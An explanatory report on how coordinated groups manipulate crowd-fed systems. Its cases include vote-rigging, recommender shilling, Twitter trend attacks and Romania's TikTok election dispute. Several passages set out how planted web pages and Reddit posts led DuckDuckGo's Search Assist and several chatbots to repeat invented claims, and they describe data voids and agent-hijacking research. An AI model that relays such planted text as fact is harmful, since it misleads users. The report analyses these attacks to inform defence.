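The true number of false entries was probably well below 200,000, because von Ahn gave that figure for all the votes the group cast after reCAPTCHA was added, and the group's later instructions told typists to save time by entering only the known word. Ben Maurer, the service's chief engineer, said it also had filters for people who always typed offensive answers. A reader objected that an inoffensive word such as "cabbage" would have worked just as well for the attackers. Maurer replied that a false result would be essentially impossible even without that filter.

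So the group voted by hand. Its members built a page that loaded three puzzles at a time, and together they cast about 200 votes a minute. Some typed for more than 40 hours. Before reCAPTCHA, Zombocom's scripts could have cast 200,000 votes in 40 minutes. *Time* closed the poll on a Friday but left the voting addresses working, and by Saturday afternoon the group had restored its message. The magazine published the results on April 27 with moot in first place, and said its technical team had stopped several attempts to hack the vote.

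Most of these details come from participants who had reason to boast, but Maurer confirmed the general picture, saying that reCAPTCHA had forced the attackers to spend hundreds of hours on a relatively small number of votes. They won the poll without corrupting the service's data.

### How a search engine came to report the president's death

In January 2026 someone created r/poisonai, a group on the discussion site Reddit whose members post absurd falsehoods, hoping AI systems will repeat them. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reports that the group has 45,000 subscribers. By August 19 it had 46,000, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which calls it r/poison. Many subscribers may only read the posts. Members used ordinary posts and comments, along with at least one forged message in which Donald Trump mourned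 his vice president.

That message belonged to a running joke that JD Vance had died of rabies. Another post said that Trump died on June 7, 2026, after Vance bit him, and that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had recommended the bite as a source of superpowers. A website called WKNA49 published the story as news. Tom's Guide took the site for a real news channel, but RTVI's Russian-language article *Обманутый пользователями соцсети ИИ "похоронил" Трампа* describes it as a fake local outlet that generates its articles with AI and uses screenshots from r/poisonai.

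By June 25, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, the AI summary that appears with its search results, was reporting the death. The summary cited WKNA49 and an ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). The ABC report was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies and did not mention Trump or Vance.

The evidence suggests that DuckDuckGo's Search Assist retrieved the false story about Trump from the web, and not that its language model had learned it. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist looks for relevant content on the web, writes a short answer from what it finds and links to one or two sources. The false answer cited a page that told the same story, and the story was less than three weeks old. The language model could have written the summary without having learned anything about rabies or Trump. Several accounts nevertheless describe this as a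 model learning a falsehood. AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's language model "absorbed" the information, and a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), attributes the error to data poisoning in its title.

The wording of the search probably also mattered. AdNews reports that people got the false answer when they asked whether the president was dead, but a screenshot shows a more leading query, "when did trump die of rabies". Almost no genuine page discusses that question, which makes it a data void, a subject with so little reliable text that a few planted pages dominate. The unrelated ABC report may have been the closest match among real news stories.

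Other AI systems did not repeat the joke as fact. RTVI reports that members of r/poisonai complained, in character, that various models still described Vance as alive and his death as satirical misinformation. One member demanded that Google do something about its AI's insensitivity. These complaints show that a popular false story on Reddit did not automatically become an AI answer, though they are not a systematic test. RTVI also mentions an earlier, similar episode involving the Brave browser's AI.

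DuckDuckGo admitted on Reddit that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist. The company corrected the result and promised updates to handle similar cases. Tom's Guide found that the tool no longer gave the false answer. The story dated the death to June 7, so the answer can't have been up for long.

The posts have lasted longer. Reddit told AdNews in August that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the group was "clearly satire". That may be clear to anyone who visits the group, but the joke is much less obvious once a site like WKNA49 has copied it in the style of a news report. Crawlers can collect both versions for future training sets, though it is not known whether any model has learned the story from them.

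### Poisoning as protest

The group is part of a wider protest against AI companies that collect other people's work from the web to train their models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who want to flood the internet with misleading text, and others who discuss uploading corrupted material in the hope that later models will absorb it. Some artists use Nightshade, a tool that makes their pictures harder for AI systems to learn from by altering them in ways people hardly notice. The protesters argue that companies will have less reason to scrape data if it becomes unreliable.

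Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews he thinks poisoning can influence what a model presents as true, but that companies will accept some poisoned data from Reddit because they also get grammar, vocabulary and jargon from it. He also sees little practical difference between what the group does and brands publishing material to influence AI answers.

TechRadar's main objection is that the protest could harm the wrong systems. Large AI companies filter and review their data, so ChatGPT is a difficult target. Hospitals, banks and government agencies often use systems with narrower training data and fewer checks, which could make them more vulnerable. TechRadar describes a hypothetical medical assistant that gives good advice on every condition except one, but names no real system that the protest has damaged this way. A joke about the vice president's bite is unlikely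 to end up in the records that train a hospital's software. The risk would be more serious if protesters planted plausible medical errors.

The methods also affect different people. Artists who alter their own pictures mainly affect developers who take them, while a false report of a president's death can mislead anyone who reads it. The company that had to apologise in this case was a search engine that lets users turn off its AI answers and runs its chat service on other companies' models.

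In the group's defence, it said it wanted to show how readily AI systems present false information as fact, and it did so with a story few people would believe. Someone selling a fake product could exploit the same weakness less openly. 404 Media reports on research in which short texts, even in single comments, could make AI agents produce spam or scam content fairly consistently.

### Who had to agree with the attackers

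Crowd size explains little about these results. A thousand people running voting programs could not help with reCAPTCHA. With Tay, a single command let any user make it say what they wanted. One page telling the story was enough to make DuckDuckGo give a false answer, and a BBC journalist had achieved a similar effect a few months earlier with a false claim about hot dogs.

reCAPTCHA accepted a reading only when people who did not know each other gave the same answer, and it decided who saw which word. Attackers therefore had to outnumber honest users among the readers of a particular word, without knowing which words their allies would see. They also had no easy way to tell whether the labels were shifting. On Twitter, Tay's attackers saw the result of each attempt almost immediately and needed nobody else's agreement. Even if Tay learned nothing from them, the public damage was done as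 soon as it posted.

Retrieval removes much of the protection that a large amount of honest data provides. The 400 million weekly puzzles helped reCAPTCHA because random assignment spread honest readers across all the words. The web contains far more honest pages than false ones, but a search tool selects the few that match the question, and someone who writes a false story can choose a subject that no honest page covers.

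Requiring users to agree on an answer would be harder for a chatbot than it was for reCAPTCHA, because a scanned word has one correct reading that almost anyone can supply, while a casual remark on Twitter often has no single correct reply. A search tool could at least require two independent sources before announcing a death, but it would also have to check what each source reported. Search Assist cited two websites for its claim that Trump had died, and only one of them mentioned him.

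## Recommendations, ratings and trending lists: recorded cases and measurements of scale

Online shops and social networks let users choose what to view, rate and share, whereas reCAPTCHA assigned its words at random. A group can therefore make one product or slogan look popular by putting all its effort into it.

### How clicks become a ranking

An average star rating is the simplest example of why coordinated behaviour works. Suppose ten customers have given a product an average of 3.5 stars. Twenty fake five-star ratings raise that to 4.5. If the 3.5 average had come from 1,000 customers, the same twenty would raise it only to 3.53. Trending lists are based on counts of recent activity, so an attacker only has to produce more posts than other subjects attract in the same few minutes or hours.

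A "customers also bought" list counts how often the same customers buy two items. Suppose a shop builds a similar list from views, showing beside each book the other titles its visitors viewed most often. If 300 people viewed an obscure book last month, and no more than 12 of them viewed any one other title, 13 pranksters could put an unrelated book at the top of its list by opening both. For a bestseller with a hundred times as many visitors and the same pattern of interest, they would need more than 1,200 people.

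Personal recommendations often rely on collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the choices of people with similar tastes. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Van Roy and Yan, 2009) describes the common nearest-neighbour version. The system stores each user's history, finds other users with similar histories, and predicts a rating from their ratings, for instance by taking a weighted average.

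An attacker can exploit that search for similar users through targeted data poisoning. He opens many accounts, uses each to rate ordinary products much as honest customers do, and gives top marks to the product he wants to sell. The ordinary ratings lead the system to match the fake accounts with real customers, and it then uses the dishonest rating in those customers' recommendations.

Honest users can make the damage worse. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) cites an experiment in which people shifted their ratings towards the prediction the site showed them. A false prediction could therefore attract sincere ratings that support it, and those would remain after the operator deleted the fake accounts. Lam and Riedl also suspected that the usual check on such a system, its average error, would not reveal an attack on a single film. This unnerved them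 because their research group ran the film site MovieLens, and someone might already have been manipulating it.

Van Roy and Yan worked out a limit on the damage for a class of algorithms they call linear. If r is the share of the data that comes from manipulators, and n is the number of products a user has already rated, then

distortion ≤ (1 ÷ n) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − r))

Distortion here measures how far the predictions move from what they would have been without the manipulated data. When ratings are either good or bad, the loss in correct predictions is at most the square root of half the distortion. If 10% of the data is manipulated and a user has rated 21 products, the distortion is at most 0.005 and the loss at most five percentage points, so a system that would have been right 80% of the time is still right at least 75% of the time. For a user who has rated only one product, the upper limit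 on the loss is 23 points. The limit falls with each further rating because the system has more evidence about whether the user resembles the honest users or the manipulators.

The result gives shops only limited reassurance. It does not hold for nearest-neighbour algorithms, which Van Roy and Yan say Amazon, Netflix and YouTube were using at the time. It also concerns the average over many products, not the one product a seller wants to promote.

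Personalisation makes manipulation less rewarding. Greg Linden (2007), in *Attacking recommender systems*, pointed out that spam on a "most popular" list reaches everybody, while a manipulated recommendation reaches only the users whose tastes the fake accounts match. A video feed such as TikTok's falls in between, because it is personal to each viewer but a video that does well with some viewers can spread to many others. TikTok's model uses earlier views, likes, comments and shares to predict what people will watch, and fake accounts can supply all of these.

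### The televangelist and the sex manual

On December 6, 2002, Amazon's page for *Six Steps to Spiritual Revival*, by the American televangelist Pat Robertson, listed a sex manual for gay men among the items that customers had also shopped for. Amazon removed the link that day. According to Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!*, a summary of a report by the technology site CNET, Amazon spokeswoman Patty Smith said an investigation by the company found that the results did not come from hundreds of customers going to the same items.

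Smith's statement rules out a common habit among shoppers but leaves several other explanations. A few people could have opened both pages repeatedly, by hand or with a program. An employee could have made the link, or the software could have had a fault. Christianity Today's *Seeking not to offend, Bush's holiday season doesn't leave anyone out* took the statement to mean that someone had tampered with the list, and blamed hackers, though Smith did not say this in the words it quoted. The magazine added that the hackers had since moved on to a "So you'd like to …" feature on the same page. That was probably the section where, according to Neowin, customers could make suggestions directly, without any hacking.

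An inside joke is somewhat plausible, because around the same time Amazon was telling people who shopped for certain books that other customers also wore clean underwear. In *Amazon doctors recommendations* (2002), a discussion on the community site MetaFilter, a commenter who claimed to be closely involved said the underwear line was meant to be funny. Another commenter wondered whether pranksters had bought Robertson's book and the manual together to create the link, but nobody offered any evidence.

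Researchers later described the episode with growing confidence. In 2004 Lam and Riedl wrote that Amazon had found its recommenders prone to "some level of abuse" on at least two occasions, and cited the CNET report for one of them. In 2009 Van Roy and Yan cited the same report and stated as fact that someone had manipulated the system, though perhaps not for money. Manipulation is the most likely explanation, because the pairing looks designed to embarrass Robertson and a small group could have produced it. But Amazon never published how many visits created the link or who made them.

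Lam and Riedl mention that eBay was continually dealing with sellers who bought good ratings from other members to improve their reputations.

### Five minutes to a fake trend

*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) provides much stronger evidence, from a study of Twitter's trending topics in Turkey. (Astroturfing means faking grassroots support.) The researchers signed a decoy account up to a scheme that promised free followers but harvested users' passwords. Over the next six months, the attackers used the account to post 563 tweets, each containing a keyword that was about to trend, and quickly deleted them. The rest of the tweet was usually a string of unrelated dictionary words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", which was apparently enough to get past Twitter's spam filters.

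Twitter updated its trending list every five minutes but did not check whether the tweets it had counted still existed. The attackers could therefore post from hundreds of accounts at once, delete everything within minutes and still get their keyword onto the list. Many of the accounts belonged to real people who were still using them, and the deletions kept them from noticing. The deletions also left the new trend empty for anyone who clicked on it, so the attackers could add new posts and appear first.

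To measure how common this was, Elmas and colleagues combined an archive of Turkish trends with a 1% sample of all tweets that also recorded deletions. They first examined 2,010 trends by hand and found 182 fake ones, the earliest from June 2015. They then wrote a rule that flagged a trend if the sample contained at least four deleted nonsense tweets about it (about 400 across all of Twitter) and more than 45% of all its nonsense tweets had been deleted. On trends they had already labelled, the rule produced no false positives and missed about 1% of the fakes. It found 19,485 fake keywords and 108,682 participating accounts in the data from June 2015 to September 2019.

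In the summer of 2019, the researchers also recorded the top 50 trends every five minutes. On an average day, attacks accounted for 47.5% of the keywords that reached Turkey's top five and 26.7% of those that reached its top ten. The top-five share peaked at 68.4% four days before the rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election that June. Turkish keywords also made up about a fifth of the worldwide top ten.

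The order of events shows that the attacks caused the trends. In 1,166 of 1,650 cases, the attackers had deleted all of their sampled tweets before the keyword appeared on the list. In about 90% of cases, deleted tweets made up at least half of the earlier discussion, so the attacks had little genuine interest to amplify. Attacked keywords typically reached the list about five minutes after the tweets, compared with a median of 63 minutes for other trends.

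Elmas and colleagues estimated that 94.8% of attacks succeeded, but they warned that this could be too high because a small attack that failed might leave no trace in a 1% sample. Their figure for how much of the list was fake could be too low, since they counted only attacks that used this method. They found no clear cases outside Turkey, but they were looking for a pattern specific to Turkish operators.

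The effect on the public varied. One attack promoted a café in the city of Samsun with a hashtag that only the attackers used. Another promoted a slogan meaning "Syrians Get Out!", which real users took up and argued about. The study shows that the attackers controlled a large part of the list and that some of their slogans then drew wide attention, but it did not measure whether anybody changed their mind.

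The list only counted tweets, so this was not data poisoning either. If Twitter had ignored deleted tweets, this version of the attack would have stopped working, and attackers would have had to leave the evidence in public view. The researchers reported the problem in July 2019, and Twitter acknowledged the attacks. They reported it again in June 2020, and Twitter promised to forward the report. In July 2020 more than half of the accounts were still on the platform, and the attacks were continuing in February 2021. A follow-up paper, *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023), describes the same routine of posting in bulk and deleting immediately, with attackers reusing their accounts from one attack to the next.

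### Counting accounts in 2025 and 2026

More recent figures mostly count fake accounts and posts, and give much less information about how the rankings changed. In November 2026, the research group Alliance4Europe reported on a network of more than 550 fake accounts on X (formerly Twitter) that it had found during the Dutch election of October 2025. Prompt Media's *România, exemplul european al manipulării electorale prin platforme digitale* (2026), a Romanian summary of the report, says the accounts published over 23,000 posts supporting far-right parties, and at least 225 of the accounts were linked to operators in Nigeria.

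The operators reused the same accounts around Hungary's election in April 2026 and then Sweden's. By August, researchers had connected 8,505 accounts in Sweden to the network. The network may have grown fifteenfold in ten months, or researchers may have become better at finding its accounts. Alliance4Europe estimated that X had removed less than 1% of the accounts identified earlier. An operator who loses so few accounts can target another country by changing the language and the names.

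Prompt Media also cites a count by Reset Tech, a group that monitors online platforms, which found 6,601 accounts that had published 962,000 pieces of AI-generated political material and collected more than four billion views in eight months. The average of over 4,000 views per item suggests that the material reached many people, but it doesn't show whether the accounts cheated to get those views or people watched because they liked the material.

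Platforms' own figures are larger still and harder to interpret. TikTok (2024) said that in Romania alone, between September and early December 2024, it had prevented nearly 45 million fake likes and more than 27 million fake follow requests, and removed over 115,000 fake accounts. These figures cover every kind of fake engagement, whether it promoted singers, shops or politicians, and include only what TikTok caught.

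### Romania's 25,000 accounts

Those months included the most consequential dispute so far over whether outsiders had manipulated a feed. On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had polled below 1% at the start of the month, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.94% of the vote. Ten days later the authorities declassified intelligence documents. On December 6, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the result.

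The most detailed claims about TikTok are in the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense*. The service described a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts, directly associated with Georgescu's campaign, that became very active two weeks before the vote. It said 797 of the original accounts had existed "since 2016" but had shown almost no activity until November 11, when the whole network became active.

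The note also describes a Telegram channel that gave supporters videos to post, hashtags and emoji to use, and advice on altering a copied video so that TikTok would treat it as original. Georgescu had declared a campaign budget of zero, but a user called "bogpr", whom the service identified as Bogdan Peșchir, paid $381,000 in one month to TikTok users who were promoting him. TikTok confirmed the payments to the Romanian authorities.

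There is good evidence that people coordinated to promote Georgescu and that some of them were paid, but the evidence for a network of 25,000 accounts is much weaker. The service did not publish a list of the accounts or explain how it had linked them. It took the fact that each account had its own internet address as a sign of a sophisticated operation, but 25,000 separate supporters would also have had separate addresses.

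The Telegram figures suggest a smaller operation, at least before the vote. The channel had 1,088 subscribers on election day and 5,005 a week later, so most of those subscribers joined after Georgescu had won the first round. TikTok told the authorities that 1,183 accounts had used one of the campaign's hashtags in all their videos. Of these, 76 existed only to promote him, while most of the others belonged to real people who posted voluntarily. A particular string of emoji with the candidate's name appeared in 2,912 comments from 83 accounts, and Georgescu's official account posted almost a quarter of those comments.

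A TikTok account can be older than the TikTok name, because TikTok absorbed the older video app Musical.ly and its users' accounts in 2018. This weakens critics' objection to the date 2016, which is that TikTok did not launch outside China under that name until 2017. The English translation of the note is also ambiguous, since "since 2016" could mean that people had opened the accounts at any time from that year on. The Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis* changed this to accounts "created in 2016" and treated the 25,000 as additional to the 797. In the note, the 797 are part of the network and make up only about 3% of it, so the case for the other 97% doesn't depend on the age of the 797.

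### What TikTok found, and when

TikTok's findings changed considerably over six weeks. In late November, TikTok (2024) said it had so far found no covert influence operation aimed at the presidential election and no sign of foreign influence. On December 6 it disclosed a network of 78 accounts, run from inside Romania, that had promoted Georgescu to 1,781 followers. By December 17 it had found a second network of 4,453 accounts, run from Turkey. On January 7 it announced that it had banned 22,764 more accounts from the second network, bringing that network's total to 27,217.

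That total is close to 25,000 but doesn't confirm that figure, because TikTok was describing something different. The accounts mainly promoted AUR, a nationalist party with its own candidate in the race, and promoted Georgescu to a smaller extent. They posted comments instead of videos and had about three followers each. TikTok concluded that someone had paid a seller of fake engagement to post the comments, but it did not know who. VSquare, an investigative news site, nevertheless described the network as focused on supporting Georgescu.

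TikTok also removed fake accounts that supported other candidates, including 21 that promoted Nicolae Ciucă and 12 that promoted Mircea Geoană. TikTok said it had taken down more than 150 accounts impersonating Georgescu and over 650 impersonating other candidates, according to the Associated Press article *TikTok defends handling of Romania election content in grilling by EU lawmakers*. One of the accounts impersonating Georgescu had 1.7 million likes on election night and was removed the next day. If most of those likes were genuine, that account may have had more influence than thousands of commenters with three followers each.

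TikTok's denials became part of a political argument in the United States. *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), a report by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff, quotes TikTok telling the European Commission on December 7, 2024 that it had "not found, nor been presented with, any evidence" of a 25,000-account network associated with Georgescu's campaign. The report uses this statement to argue that the case for annulling the election was unproven and that European regulators were the ones interfering.

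The quotation needs some caution because TikTok wrote it before disclosing the larger network, although that network worked mainly for AUR and so doesn't directly contradict it. TikTok also had an interest in the answer, because the Commission was asking whether it had done enough to prevent manipulation. But the company had account records that the Romanian service lacked, and its failure to find the alleged network is the best evidence against the 25,000 figure.

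The committee also cites press reports from December 2024, based on evidence from Romania's tax authority, that another Romanian party had paid for the supposed Russian campaign. If that is true, it weakens the claim that Russia was behind the promotion, but the promotion would still not have been spontaneous. Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, still maintains that Russia ran a disinformation campaign that benefited Georgescu. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal reported that on December 3, 2026, Dan also said he could confirm that Georgescu had ties to Russia. He named no one involved and promised details in a later report.

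### The feed and the vote

TikTok's public updates do not estimate how much the coordinated accounts changed what its feed recommended. Even a complete list of those accounts would not show this. TikTok could estimate it by calculating how often it would have recommended Georgescu's videos if those accounts had never liked or commented on them. The calculation would be difficult because some real viewers liked the videos only after the feed had shown them, and those likes then helped spread the videos further.

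The Romanian Intelligence Service proposed another reason for Georgescu's visibility. It said TikTok had classified the network's posts as entertainment and shown them without restriction, but had classified rival candidates' posts as political and filtered them heavily. If so, Georgescu would have had an advantage in the feed even without fake likes. TikTok says it classified every candidate's official account as political, but that would not have covered the thousands of supporters who posted from their own accounts.

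Showing that the feed affected the vote is harder still. In the polls the intelligence service cites, Georgescu rose from under 1% in early November to 6.2% in the middle of the month and 10.6% on November 20 and 21. The timing fits a campaign that intensified on November 11. But three days after the last poll he received more than twice that share of the vote, so either many voters decided at the last moment or the polls had undercounted his supporters. If the polls had undercounted them, the polls are also a poor guide to when his support began to grow.

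While the fake accounts were promoting him, influencers with large audiences also recommended him, some without disclosing that their posts were advertising. Šlerka and Stănoiu (2024), in *How TikTok Almost Won the Presidency for Romania’s Far-Right Candidate*, found that other social networks and paid advertisements helped too. The Wilson Center quotes Anda Iulia Solea, a lecturer in cybercrime, who concluded that widespread frustration with the mainstream parties largely drove his popularity. Fake comments may have persuaded some voters, but nobody has found a way to distinguish them from voters who were persuaded by an influencer or wanted to punish the government.

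Alliance4Europe nonetheless calls the annulled election the clearest European case of electoral manipulation made possible by platforms, according to Prompt Media. That fairly describes the attempt and its political consequences, but the evidence does not show that manipulation of TikTok's algorithm decided who came first.

Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* identified 323 TikTok accounts that impersonated candidates or parties, over five weeks of monitoring before the May 2025 rerun. Comparing this count with the 25,000 figure cannot establish whether manipulation had declined, because the two came from different kinds of search.

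The European Commission might eventually answer the question about the feed. It opened formal proceedings against TikTok on December 17, 2024, under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. More than a year later, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told members of the European Parliament that the Commission was still collecting facts and data, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026).

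The inquiry was still open in October 2026. Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România* reports that the Commission is examining whether TikTok did enough about the risk that coordinated or automated accounts would use its recommendation system to amplify content artificially. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the case now also draws on every later election in Europe. The Commission can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Adevărul's *România a cerut prea târziu sprijinul Comisiei Europene pentru prevenirea interferenţelor electorale* puts that maximum at almost $2 billion, based on the company's estimated advertising income for 2025. The Commission could impose the fine for poor precautions alone, without establishing how many people saw Georgescu's videos because of fake accounts.

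## Tests by researchers and journalists on services in use

People who manipulate a service as a test know exactly what they put in and can compare the results with and without it. By contrast, outsiders cannot tell what TikTok's feed would have shown Romanians without the fake accounts. Kaspersky Lab ran such a test in 2010 with its ten fake detections, and researchers and journalists have run similar ones on video sites, shops, review sites, maps and chatbots.

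### False histories on YouTube, Google and Amazon

In *Take This Personally* (2013), Xing, Meng and colleagues tested whether a stranger could change what a particular person sees by adding false entries to that person's history. They used cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site as if the visitor had clicked something there. If someone opened such a page while logged in to YouTube, it would add videos they had never watched to their viewing history without their noticing.

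At the time, YouTube chose two of the suggestions beside each video according to the viewer's history. The researchers picked 100 popular channels and promoted 25 videos from each on newly created accounts. The promoted videos filled both places in all 114 test viewings. The researchers also promoted a video of their own, after volunteers had watched it together with a second video fewer than 70 times. It appeared among the suggestions on the manipulated accounts but not on untouched ones.

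New accounts are easy targets because they contain no real history. The researchers therefore recruited 22 volunteers who had used YouTube extensively, and 14 of them saw a promoted video beside each of three videos they chose to watch. Ten volunteers let the researchers examine their accounts. The attack tended to work less well on accounts with longer histories, but one with almost 3,500 earlier viewings still showed promoted videos nearly 80% of the time. The volunteers watched their three videos right after the attack, so the test could not measure how long the effect lasted.

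On Google's search engine, the effect was either brief or rare. Google adjusted results to a user's last few searches. By adding false searches, the researchers moved up 371 (44%) of 846 pages that were already among the first ten results. They also moved 358 (28%) of 1,290 pages from the second or third page of results to the first. Many of these gains were only a place or two. A page in tenth place moved up 63% of the time, but a page in second place reached the top only 1% of the time. The effect wore off after four more searches or ten minutes, whichever came first.

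Xing and colleagues also tried to change the long-term profile that Google kept of each user. This worked for 17% of the pages that were already among the first ten results, and for fewer than 1% of lower-ranked pages. The researchers tried 25 sets of search terms for each page and counted a success if any of them worked, so these rates overstate how often a single set worked. The effect often lasted, with 72 of 100 sampled pages still in a better position after 60 further searches.

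Amazon's home page recommended products according to what a visitor had recently viewed or searched for. The researchers tried to promote the 100 best-selling products in each of 32 categories and succeeded about 78% of the time. For gift cards the success rate was only 5%, and their attempts kept bringing up Amazon's own cards. Obscure products were also harder to promote because few customers had bought them with other products. Amazon used only the most recent activity, so a few real searches would probably have pushed out the false ones.

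The paper includes no response from the three companies. It says they could block this attack by accepting only requests that carry a code issued by their own pages, but they could then no longer collect data from people's activity on other sites.

### Fake visits that change everyone's list

Each attack in the 2013 tests affected only a person who opened the attacker's page. Yang and Gong, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, went after the lists that every visitor sees, such as "People who viewed this also viewed". A list of this kind had paired Pat Robertson's book with a sex manual in 2002. Their 2017 paper gives a formula, taken from Google's published description of YouTube's system, for how closely two videos are related:

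similarity = number of times people watched both ÷ (views of the first × views of the second)

Suppose a video has 5,000 views, and the last suggestion on its list is a popular video with 20,000 views, where 300 people have watched both. An attacker wants to replace the popular video with an obscure one that has 1,000 views and no viewers in common with the first. Under this formula, 16 fake visits to both the first video and the obscure one are enough, because they count for slightly more than the popular video's 300 real ones. Dividing by the number of views keeps popular videos from filling every list but makes obscure videos easy to promote. YouTube limited the problem somewhat by excluding videos with very few views.

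For the live test, the researchers used one server and a service costing about $10 a month that let them switch between internet addresses around the world. They spent a week estimating how each site's lists worked and three weeks sending fake visits. On YouTube, they sent about 2,400 every 12 hours. By the end, each of 20 randomly chosen videos had appeared on the lists of more than 200 other videos on average. Those other videos had more than 600,000 views in total, but that figure mostly reflects their past audience. The researchers did not measure how many people saw or clicked on the planted suggestions.

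They also pushed 20 other videos off lists that had included them. This took more fake visits, because several competing videos had to overtake each one before it dropped off.

The effects were smaller on other services. On Yelp, a chosen restaurant appeared on the lists of more than 20 others on average, though the researchers could not move some entries, possibly because their owners had paid for the position. On LinkedIn, where the researchers used five real people's accounts, a chosen person appeared on about 15 additional lists. A smaller share of attempts succeeded on eBay than on YouTube. Yang and Gong say this is because eBay does not show how often people have viewed an item, so they wasted many fake visits on lists they could not change.

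The Amazon result needs the most caution. Amazon based a product's list on views only until the product had sold about five times in a certain period, then switched to a list based on purchases. The researchers' statistics exclude products whose lists had switched, so the published success rate covers only products that hardly anyone was buying. Faking purchases would have cost far more than faking views.

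The researchers reported the attacks to the companies, but their paper includes no replies. In a simulation, rounding the public view counts to ranges of 2,000 reduced the effect of an attack by about 40%. By then YouTube had already described a newer, more complex recommendation system, and the researchers did not know whether fake visits would work on it.

### What a single false vote does

Fake visits can put a video in front of people, but they may not make people think better of it. A comment may have a high score because earlier ratings influenced its readers, or simply because it is good. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that he, Lev Muchnik and Sinan Aral needed a randomised experiment to distinguish between these explanations. For five months they gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a false vote either for or against. According to UPI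 (2013), the site's operator collaborated in the experiment, but the researchers could not name the site for legal reasons.

MIT News reports that the experiment involved 101,281 comments. After a false vote in favour, the next person to see the comment was 32% more likely to vote for it too, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. False votes against a comment attracted more negative votes, but also enough positive ones to cancel them out. False votes in favour raised ratings under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, fun or general news.

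Taylor and his colleagues concluded that the false vote worked at least partly by changing people's opinions. They had followed the same users over time, so they could check whether the vote had simply attracted more people who tend to vote generously, and they found little sign of this.

Duncan Watts, a Microsoft researcher who had studied social influence, asked whether the bias towards positive votes was unique to this site. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) partly answers this with an experiment on Reddit, in which a program cast one random vote on each of tens of thousands of posts and comments between September 2013 and January 2014. An upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, not counting the false vote itself. The results for comments were almost the reverse of the earlier study's. Upvotes produced no clear gain in the average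 score, while downvotes lowered it by 37%, with no sign that other users corrected them.

One likely reason is that Reddit puts comments with higher scores nearer the top, while the earlier site ordered them only by time. A vote against a Reddit comment therefore makes it harder to find, and users cannot correct the score of a comment they never see. The averages are also less precise than they look, because a few very popular posts and comments can shift them considerably.

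Both experiments show that one false vote can change how honest people vote, but neither tested a real campaign, in which hundreds of accounts might vote for the same comment and attract moderators' attention.

### An invented restaurant and an empty street

Oobah Butler, a British journalist who had once been paid to write false reviews, tested TripAdvisor in 2017 with a fake restaurant. He wrote in *Vice* that he listed his garden shed in south London as an exclusive restaurant called The Shed at Dulwich and got friends and acquaintances to review it. The listing started in 18,149th place in London and reached first about six months later. When people called to book a table, he told them it was full.

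TripAdvisor answered that the test was unrealistic because only journalists have a reason to invent a restaurant. That is fair, but real restaurants have a strong reason to buy reviews. The shed did have an advantage over them, since it had no customers who could leave honest bad reviews.

Navigation apps estimate traffic from the movements of their users' phones. In 2016 Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, showed that software imitating many phones could make Waze display traffic jams that did not exist. In 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert slowly pulled a cart containing 99 second-hand smartphones along nearly empty streets, and Google Maps marked the streets as congested. Google replied that it could already tell cars from motorcycles in several countries, but could not yet recognise a wagon.

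Weckert published a video but no measurements, so it isn't clear how reliably the trick worked. Quiet streets also made it easier, because on a busy road, data from drivers moving at normal speed would have contradicted the cart's. The false jam would have disappeared soon after he left, since the map relies on current data from phones.

### The best hot-dog eater in technology journalism

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tried to get chatbots to repeat a lie about himself. He told Scientific American, in the interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he had received a tip about how people were manipulating AI tools. He published an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put himself first. It cited a South Dakota championship he had made up. Some of the other journalists on the list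 were also invented, and the real ones had given their permission.

A journalist spent 20 minutes writing an article that falsely claimed he was a hot dog eating champion. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini chatbot and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Claude may have found the page and discounted it, or it may never have fetched the page, which would be a very different kind of resistance.

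The chatbots must have retrieved the claim from the web, because a day is far too short to train and release a new model. The false answers would therefore probably have stopped soon after the page came down. The test would be hard to repeat with the same question now, because a chatbot that searches for it will find many news articles explaining the hoax.

Germain had picked a data void. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that hardly anyone had searched for the subject. His result is weak evidence about subjects that many reliable pages cover, and chatbots did well on the 30 political falsehoods in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). But many commercial questions have few good answers online. A small company's new product may have no independent reviews, and the company can easily publish a page that ranks the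 product first.

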